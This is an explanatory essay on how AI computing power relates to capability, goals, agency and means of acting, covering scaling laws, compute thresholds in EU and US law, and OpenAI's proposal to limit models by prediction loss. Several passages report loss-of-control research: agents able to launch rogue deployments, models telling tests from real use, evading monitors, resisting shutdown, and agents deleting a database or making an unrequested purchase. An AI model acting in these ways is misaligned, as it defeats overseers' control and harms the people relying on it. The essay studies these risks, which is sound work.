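# How an AI system's computing power relates to its goals, agency and ability to act

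## Computing power, capability, goals, agency and means of acting

An AI system's computing power is the amount of calculation used to make and run it. Systems with more computing power can generally do more, so some laws and many company policies use it, or the capability it yields, as a sign of how dangerous a system might be. The danger also depends on the system's goals, how independently it acts and what means it has to affect the world.

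Few people would consider a language model, a program that produces text, equally dangerous in the following three settings, even though the computing power used to train it is the same in each. In a chat window, it answers questions, and most of the harm it could do would come through the people who read its answers. Inside a company, it has the passwords to the servers and the payment system and works overnight with nobody checking each step. In the third setting, a criminal uses it to write fraudulent emails and look for weak points in a hospital's network.

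The type of institution that uses an AI system is a poor guide to what the system can do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares a system that transcribes archive documents for an army with one that helps the same army choose targets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a customer-service chatbot with a system that has access to cloud computing and so, unlike the chatbot, has opportunities to set up new machines or copy its own files elsewhere.

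### The five notions

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. Inference compute is the computing power needed to run the trained model, and it grows when the model reasons at length or when many copies work at once.

Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task and what the task requires. Propensity is how likely a system is to try a given kind of act when it has the chance. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *Lessons from a Chimp* with the example of shutdown. A system may try to stop researchers from switching it off without knowing how to reach the relevant commands, so it has the propensity but lacks the capability. Another system may be able to block a shutdown when instructed to, but never try otherwise.

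A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about across changing circumstances. The changing circumstances matter because different goals can produce the same behaviour in a fixed setting. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Until then, nobody could have told from the agent's behaviour whether its goal was to collect the coin or to reach that spot. The definition leaves open whether a system wants anything the way a person does.

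Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals over time by choosing its own actions, without step-by-step instruction. Some writers use the word more broadly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses it for a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances" (means of acting), each a matter of degree. The narrower sense is more useful for asking whether a system that has one of these properties will also have the others. In this sense, goal-directedness, the extent to which a system uses its capability to pursue a goal, is one measurable part of agency.

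Affordances are close to what this section's title calls means of acting: the tools, permissions, accounts, money, machines and people through which a system can affect the world. A system can have a tool without having permission to use it. Stix and colleagues point out, for example, that a system may be able to open and read a social media site but lack permission to post.

### How developers make and run a language model

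Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers or "weights", to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more probable. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but isn't tailored to any particular task.

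In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model produces outputs, something scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may reflect people's preferences between answers, or an automatic check such as whether a computer program runs or a calculation is correct.

Running the model is called inference. A user supplies a prompt and the computer calculates the continuation piece by piece, normally without changing the weights. Reasoning models first write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", which requires more calculation and tends to help on hard problems in mathematics, programming and science.

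A scaffold is software around the model that gives it memory and tools. It passes the model's output to a tool such as a web browser, feeds the result back as new input, and repeats this until the task ends. The term "AI agent" usually refers to a model in a scaffold.

A system can acquire goals at more than one of these stages. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a model that has only learned the patterns of human text is not goal-directed, and developers typically make it so through later training on instructions and human feedback. A scaffold can also give a model a goal by stating it in each prompt, since even a base model will then produce roughly what a person with that goal would have written. Two systems can therefore share a base model and nearly all of their training compute but still differ a good deal in goals and agency.

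### Expected harm as a product

A simple formula puts these notions together:

expected harm = chance of an attempt × chance of success, given capability and means × size of the harm

An invented example shows how attempt rate, success rate and damage combine to determine expected harm. Suppose a strong system attempts something harmful once in every 1,000 opportunities and succeeds 90% of the time, which gives 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 successful harmful acts per opportunity. A weaker system makes an attempt at 5 opportunities in every 100 and succeeds 30% of the time, which gives 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. If each success does the same damage, the weaker system causes almost 17 times as much expected harm. The strong system causes more if its attempt rate rises above one in 60, or if its successes each do more than about 17 times the damage. A gap that large is easy to imagine, since a system that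 can break into a bank can probably gain access to more than one that can only guess passwords.

The intention behind an attempt may be the system's own or a user's. The chance of an attempt directed by a criminal is the chance that a criminal asks, multiplied by the chance that the system complies.

An AI system can cause an accident without intending to. Stix and colleagues cite a system that deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. In such cases, the first factor becomes the rate of errors. Greater capability probably lowers that rate, but it also encourages people to trust the system with more. Stix and colleagues expect some "pure malfunctions" to remain even if developers learn to give AI systems exactly the goals they intend.

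Specialists in other kinds of risk use similar formulas. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a computer security method that combines how often threats occur, how vulnerable the target is and how large the loss would be. British guidance on employees who turn against their employer lists capability, opportunity and motivation as the necessary precursors of harmful behaviour. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares that guidance with a safety argument about AI at a company it calls RobotCorp, and finds that the argument covered capability and opportunity but had little on motivation. This gap is understandable, because tests can show what a system is able to do and an administrator can list its permissions, but it is much harder to establish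 what the system would try unprompted.

### What loss of control would require

Bengio and colleagues analyze loss of control in the same way. They define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. They say this would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity.

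An AI system's relevant capabilities include carrying out long plans, deceiving or evading overseers, persuading people and making working copies of itself. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough, and at what level. The propensity could come from a person who designs or instructs a system to undermine control, or from misalignment, which means that the system's goals or tendencies conflict with what its developers or users intend. For the environment, Bengio and colleagues consider how critical the surrounding systems are and what the AI system can access and has permission to do. Access and permissions mainly affect the chance of success, while criticality affects the size of the harm, so where a system is installed can change two factors in the formula at once.

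Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The evaluation group METR assessed a smaller danger somewhat later, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It examined agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions the agents could take), motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security measures. METR expected that limit to loosen substantially within months as capabilities advanced.

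If loss of control requires several conditions together, completely removing any one of them should prevent it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* draws this conclusion for most categories of the risk, and proposes a system that estimates probabilities and pursues no goals. Real restrictions seldom remove a condition entirely, which is presumably why the proposal also minimizes the system's means of acting.

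### Whether the factors are independent

The formula remains valid when its factors influence one another, provided that each is conditional on the one before. With A for an attempt and S for a success, and on the assumption that failed attempts do no damage:

expected harm = P(A) × P(S | A) × E(harm | A and S)

Here P(S | A) is the success rate among the attempts that occur, and the last term is the average harm among the successes. An analyst who measures each factor separately and multiplies the averages can get the wrong result.

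Suppose an AI system works in 100 offices, 20 of them badly guarded. Its attempts to cause harm would succeed half the time in the badly guarded offices and never in the rest, so its average success rate is 10%. If it attempts harm at one opportunity in ten in the badly guarded offices and nowhere else, its average attempt rate is 2%. Multiplying these averages gives a rate of successful harm of 0.2%. The true rate is 20% × 10% × 50% = 1%, five times higher, because the system makes its attempts only where they can succeed. Telling the two kinds of office apart is a capability, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at the related skill of distinguishing tests from real use. Jackson and colleagues warn that simple cyber-risk models often treat their variables as independent or only weakly related. They see an advantage in Bayesian networks, which represent how the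 probability of one event depends on others, though experts find it hard to supply reliable numbers for them.

Capability can also make a model's propensity to misbehave harder to measure. In its August 2026 risk report, the AI developer Anthropic expressed misalignment risk as products of probabilities. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on that report, many of Anthropic's low estimates depend on the claim that its models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight covertly. A clean record is good evidence of a low propensity if a model cannot hide misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence if it can.

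### Capability as the danger, or as one factor among several

Some argue that capability itself is the danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that risk often stems from capability, because models have both beneficial and harmful uses, and that developers commonly use capability as a proxy for risk. Once a powerful model is widely available, somebody will try to misuse it, whatever the model's own tendencies. A capable enough system might also make up for whatever else it lacks. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that future systems will either persuade people to give them more access or bypass the restrictions on their own.

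The case is stronger when the system has many opportunities, because a single success is enough to cause irreversible harm. The strong system in the invented example has only a 0.0009 probability of success at each opportunity, but over 1,000 independent opportunities the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.0009)^1000, or about 59%. Over 10,000 opportunities, it exceeds 99.9%.

The rival view, that capability is one factor among several, rests on differences between systems of similar ability. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 29 tasks to score 13 models on misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. They also ran the models through 400 simulated cases, counting a failure only when a model completed the harmful objective without a monitor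 noticing. The combined score correlated with the models' average failure rates at 0.84, and at 0.57 when they compared individual models in individual scenarios. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to failure, which Huang and colleagues attribute to evasion of monitoring. The result should be treated with caution as a forecast of real events, because the team built its scenarios from the same factors that the score measures.

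This view is also attractive in practice because an organisation can decide today what a system may access. Researchers, as Stix and colleagues stress, have not agreed on which capabilities would make loss of control possible or at what level.

The experiment by Huang and colleagues also gives the opposing side some support. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen models with step-by-step reasoning switched on, which uses extra computation at the time of use, were more capable than the versions without it and showed stronger misaligned motives. If that pattern is general, and if capable systems also tend to obtain their own means of acting, then computing power tracks much of the danger and is roughly the right basis for legal thresholds, which are set in FLOP. Those thresholds would miss much of the danger if the orthogonality thesis is correct, so that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost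 any final goal, and if intelligence by itself brings little power in the world.

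## How computing power becomes capability

The computing power that pretraining takes depends mainly on two choices by the developer: how many parameters (adjustable weights) the model has, and how much text it learns from. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, a standard approximation for training compute C is:

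C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Running the finished model needs only the first two, so a model with half the parameters takes roughly half as much computation per token.

### From compute to loss

Pretraining lowers the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. For each token, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the reported figure is the average. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula, or "scaling law", to the results:

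L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can guess every next word. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is from limited training. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

To test their conclusions, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these numbers the two formulas give:

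C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times the compute, a developer could multiply both parameters and tokens by √10, or about 3.2. The loss would then be 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118, or about 1.86. Another tenfold increase would bring it to about 1.81, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and reduces the loss by less.

The main finding of Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 was that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to Kaplan's team using the same training schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

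The constants themselves turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot, and found that the formula fitted them poorly. It also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made matters worse. The corrected law is:

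L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The revised formula predicts a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla, falling to 1.92 with ten times the compute. Its best ratio is still close to 20 tokens per parameter, so the practical advice hasn't changed. But the estimate of E, the floor that loss approaches, moved by about 0.13. That is more than the improvement either version predicts from a tenfold increase in compute, so the formula can't reliably show how far loss can eventually fall. Researchers are also still revising the formula's shape. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different form that had smaller prediction errors in most of its comparisons.

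### Why a small fall in loss can matter

A fall from 1.94 to 1.86 is only about 4%, but most of the 1.94 is the floor, which training cannot remove. The rest falls from 0.25 to 0.17, or by about 29%. The loss is also measured per token, so small differences compound over a long text. A fall of 0.072 per token makes a typical 100-token passage e^7.2, or more than a thousand, times as probable. And because the loss is an average over all tokens, a model can improve a great deal on the few that contain the answer to a calculation while the average barely changes.

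In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models with between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP and measured how loss related to accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Loss on the test questions fell predictably with compute, and accuracy followed loss along an S-shaped curve that also fitted models from other developers. A small fall in loss therefore raises accuracy a lot in the middle of the curve but only slightly at either end. How well compute predicted loss depended heavily on the wording of the questions, with compute explaining 28% of the variation in the usual multiple-choice format and 68% in another.

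Capability can jump even more sharply on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of the tasks. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90%. The model goes from unreliable to fairly dependable, though a test of single steps would hardly show the improvement.

### Better algorithms and data

The scaling law holds for one way of training on one kind of data. DeepMind had earlier used the same amount of compute as Chinchilla's to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Gopher answered 60.0% of MMLU questions correctly and Chinchilla 67.6%. On BIG-bench, another collection of tasks, the models scored 54.4% and 65.1%. The original formula gives Gopher a loss of about 1.99. A model with Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters could have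 reached that loss with about a quarter of the compute, or a little over 40% using the corrected constants.

Developers now often depart from Chinchilla's ratio on purpose. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta trained its LLaMA-3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. By the 6ND rule, this took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Chinchilla's training did, though the model is about a ninth of the size. The developer uses more training compute than that level of performance requires in exchange for a model that takes less compute to run.

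Reusing an existing model also saves compute. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that distillation and related methods can cut the training compute needed for a given level of capability by up to about a factor of ten. They estimate that model expansion, in which a developer enlarges an already trained model, saves 20% to 76%. Counting only the compute used to train the new model would leave out the compute used to train the existing one.

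Counting only the final training run would also leave out the computing power used for experiments. The research group Epoch AI compared spending at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs used only a minority of each company's research and development compute. Some of the rest presumably went to finding better training methods.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only to about a third. Cheaper chips account for part of the general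 trend. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may overstate the trend, because distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

### Reinforcement learning

The formula for pretraining loss has no term for the compute that goes into reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-curve as this kind of compute increases:

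R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R₀ is the starting score, R_max the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s the steepness. Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 80%, with s equal to 1. It scores 50% at C_mid, about 75% with ten times that compute and 79% with a hundred times. After that, more of the same training adds almost nothing. The starting model also matters a good deal. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that covers these experiments, notes that a larger model, using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, overtook one with 8 billion parameters.

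The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that scaling up reinforcement learning brings poor returns. He uses OpenAI's charts of how o1, its first reasoning model, scored on a mathematics competition. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Both trends were fairly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take about 100 × 100, or 10,000, times more reinforcement learning compute.

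Companies could afford increases of that size at first because they were using so little compute for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds about 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concludes that most further gains from this approach will have to come from letting models reason for longer, which users pay for each time they use the model.

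Ord offers a possible reason in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model can learn perhaps 3 bits of information from every token. In reinforcement learning on tasks that a model either passes or fails, it may write 10,000 or even a million tokens before receiving a single bit. Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. The bits are also not equally useful, since whether a proof worked is probably worth more than the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Scores for partial success could also supply more information. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning produces great depth in the skills that developers choose to train, but less of the unplanned breadth that came from pretraining.

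Epoch AI agrees that the gains come largely with longer reasoning but doubts the figure of 10,000. The o1 charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and training methods have probably improved since. Epoch AI cites a much smaller-scale comparison in which a better method had more than twice the slope of a common one. Doubling the slope of OpenAI's line would reduce the 10,000 to about 100.

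Later results have not settled the disagreement. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale both fit the data almost perfectly, because the S-curve levels off only at amounts of compute most researchers cannot afford. Its forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) made accurate predictions across a hundredfold increase, but for programs playing two video games. Neither range is close to 10,000-fold. Ord's figure is best read as a description of OpenAI's early reasoning models. The better-supported part of the argument is that reinforcement learning and inference compute work together, since the training makes long reasoning productive.

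### Scaffolds and other changes after training

Developers can also improve a finished model with little extra computation. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, usually improves particular skills more than general ability. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning with 14.4% as much compute as the original training raises a language model's general performance by about 2%. Narrow skills can improve much more. They show that Minerva, a model Google fine-tuned on mathematics, made marked gains in test scores with less than a tenth of the original compute.

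A scaffold changes what a model can do without altering its weights. Take again the task with 100 steps and a model that gets each one right 99% of the time. Suppose the scaffold tests every step, catches every error and allows one retry, which is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. The chance of failing a given step then drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of completing the task rises from 37% to 99%. Real tests miss some errors and models often repeat their mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller, but it could still exceed the gain from a good deal more training.

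Nobody has a reliable general estimate of how much training compute a scaffold is worth. Pistillo and Villalobos list scaffolding among the techniques that need more research, and note that even the existing estimates for other techniques come from experiments that were not designed to produce them. The value must also vary with the model, because a model that cannot interpret an error message gains nothing from seeing it.

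### Inference compute

Extra inference compute can partly make up for less training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than the most economical amount usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times more inference compute reduces it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

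An advantage of those two fields is that a computer can often check the answer. If a model solves a problem on average once in 1,000 independent attempts and a checker recognises the solution, the chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts succeeds is more than 99%. Without a checker, somebody has to find the right answer among thousands of wrong ones. Repetition doesn't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

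OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a very large use of inference compute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

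OpenAI gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, along with the ability to run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. It also used Codex, its programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

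If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century. They produced around 130 billion output tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, an average of 13 million per agent. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

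It is hard to say how much of the achievement came from inference compute. The model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced it with a further-trained version during the work. OpenAI did not report what 10,000 copies of an older model could do. Outside information also helped, because OpenAI began after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium problems. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related questions with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, has challenged OpenAI's account of how its work began. OpenAI announced only one further solution from the other 170 billion tokens, the one for fluids without viscosity.

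The result does show that training compute is a poor measure of what a model's owner can do with it. The same weights can run one agent or 10,000 cooperating agents, but only someone who can pay to run all 10,000 has the abilities of the group. That advantage may not last long. If costs continue to fall at the rate Epoch AI estimates, a $6.5 million project would cost between $65,000 and $260,000 two years later.

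### Hardware without the right program

These gains depend on training as well as fast chips. A copy of Chinchilla with its 70 billion weights set at random would perform as many operations per token, but it would write gibberish and score about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing. Finding Chinchilla's actual weights took 5.9 × 10^23 operations and a great deal of human writing.

Before such programs existed, some researchers tried to judge the prospects for AI by comparing computers with brains. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, whose detection of edges and motion was fairly well understood. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the same job. Since the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, matching the whole brain would take around 10^14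 instructions per second, which he expected cheap machines to reach in the 2020s.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares several methods for estimating this, including ones based on the signals that pass between neurons and on the energy the brain uses. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 floating-point operations per second would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, and unlikely that more than 10^21 would be needed. A single Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations per second.

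The comparisons helped answer the claim that no practical computer could ever be fast enough. Moravec also used them to explain the slow progress of early AI, which ran on machines with about as much processing power as an insect. But Carlsmith's estimate assumes that somebody already has the right software, and doesn't account for how hard it would be to find. At 10^15 operations per second, a brain would take almost 19 years to perform as many operations as went into training Chinchilla. Yet Chinchilla could only continue a piece of text, while a 19-year-old can learn to drive in a few weeks.

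## Computing power and prediction loss as measures of danger

The European Union and California both use training compute to decide which AI models need special safety measures. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, about 17 times the compute used to train Chinchilla. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and guard against theft. The developer can argue that the model is less dangerous than its training compute suggests, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model trained with less compute. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules.

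California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Anyone who releases such a model must publish information about it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act has the same compute threshold.

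The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Developers had to report models above that level to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the order set the level at 10^23, a thousand times lower, so even this early rule did not treat the same amount of compute as equally dangerous in every field.

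### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend using training compute as a first filter. More compute usually brings more capability, and a developer can work out a training run's compute before starting it. Outsiders can check the figure against the number of chips and the length of the run. A capability test needs a trained model, and its result depends on how hard the testers try.

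Compute also tracks cost. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 FLOP cost about $140 million. A threshold at that level therefore does not affect universities or small companies.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed compute thresholds to work well. For example, Meta's LLaMA-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger model released a year earlier, in 2023. By the 6ND rule, Falcon's training on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about five times as much as LLaMA's. Risk also depends on the training data, how well the developer has trained the model to behave safely, and where people deploy it. Hooker would prefer thresholds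 that are updated as the field changes and used alongside other measures of risk.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They want regulators to use compute only to choose which models to examine more closely, and to base the choice of precautions on capability tests and other evidence. This is a good answer to the complaint that many large models are harmless, since a false alarm leads only to some testing and paperwork for the developer. It doesn't help with a small model that is dangerous, because regulators never examine models below the compute threshold. They could lower the threshold, but they would have to keep lowering it. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^25 in a little over two years.

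In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models fell below the American threshold. According to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. They included models that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one training run, though it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments and for generating training data. Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June 2026.

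McCandlish's "most" allows for exceptions. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion page on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov thinks the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more computing power than the SB 53 threshold. If so, the threshold covers Anthropic's best models but misses some that are nearly as strong.

The disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large groups of chips. backslashN points to Plan A, a proposal to make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Smaller training runs make that assumption less safe. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Fable 5 might have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that methods found since then cut the compute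 needed by a factor of three, so matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. At the chip speed assumed above, that would occupy 10,000 chips for more than nine months, which would be hard to hide.

### OpenAI's proposal to use prediction loss

If the main weakness of compute as a measure is that it doesn't account for better methods, regulators or companies could instead measure what the training achieved. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss for this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). On 22 November he published OpenAI's own loss figures, which AI companies normally keep secret. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen code from OpenAI's internal codebase.

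Pachocki describes pretraining as building a "compressor", which is mathematically equivalent to building a predictor. An ideal code spends −log₂(p) bits on a token to which the model gave probability p, so the better a model predicts a text, the smaller the compressed file can be. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a loss of about 0.904 nats, or 1.30 bits, per token. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761 nats, and an unreleased model from the same month reached 0.732 nats, or 1.06 bits. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct next token rose from 40% with GPT-4o to 48% with the unreleased model.

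According to 机器之心's summary, Pachocki argues for loss because one number covers a wide range of abilities and doesn't reach a maximum as ordinary benchmarks do. Developers can use it as a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test, and can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks. Because loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, Tenobrus, who works at METR but was posting personally, called it a much better basis for limits than compute, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

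The proposal was that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's forecast that more transformative capabilities will appear at losses of about 0.68 to 0.7. He did not know what those capabilities would be, but he also expected models in that range to be harder to audit and better at recognising tests.

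OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He called Pachocki's essay the most important thing the company had published in some time, and said common limits would be wise and would help with safety and control. AI companies had already agreed to establish safety standards under the White House Accords, and Altman thought discussing perplexity could further that aim.

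Some people who want a slowdown think limiting individual models is a mistake. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argues that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit held, so capability could jump as soon as the limit ended or somebody stole the work. He would rather cap the compute that companies use. This cap applies to research as a whole, so it avoids some of the problems with thresholds for single training runs.

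### The acceleration since early 2026

OpenAI's pretraining losses fell slowly for three years and then quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data, joined at a breakpoint in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR's range for the speed-up is roughly four to ten times.

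If the recent rate continues, a model with a loss of 0.732 would be followed by one at 0.70, the edge of Pachocki's window, in about two and a half months. At the earlier rate, it would take nearly a year and a half.

Two straight lines fitted to a dozen models can't show why the slope changed. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers the unexciting explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power it already had. If so, part of the acceleration is catching up and should fade. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve could be a product of how it was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test data.

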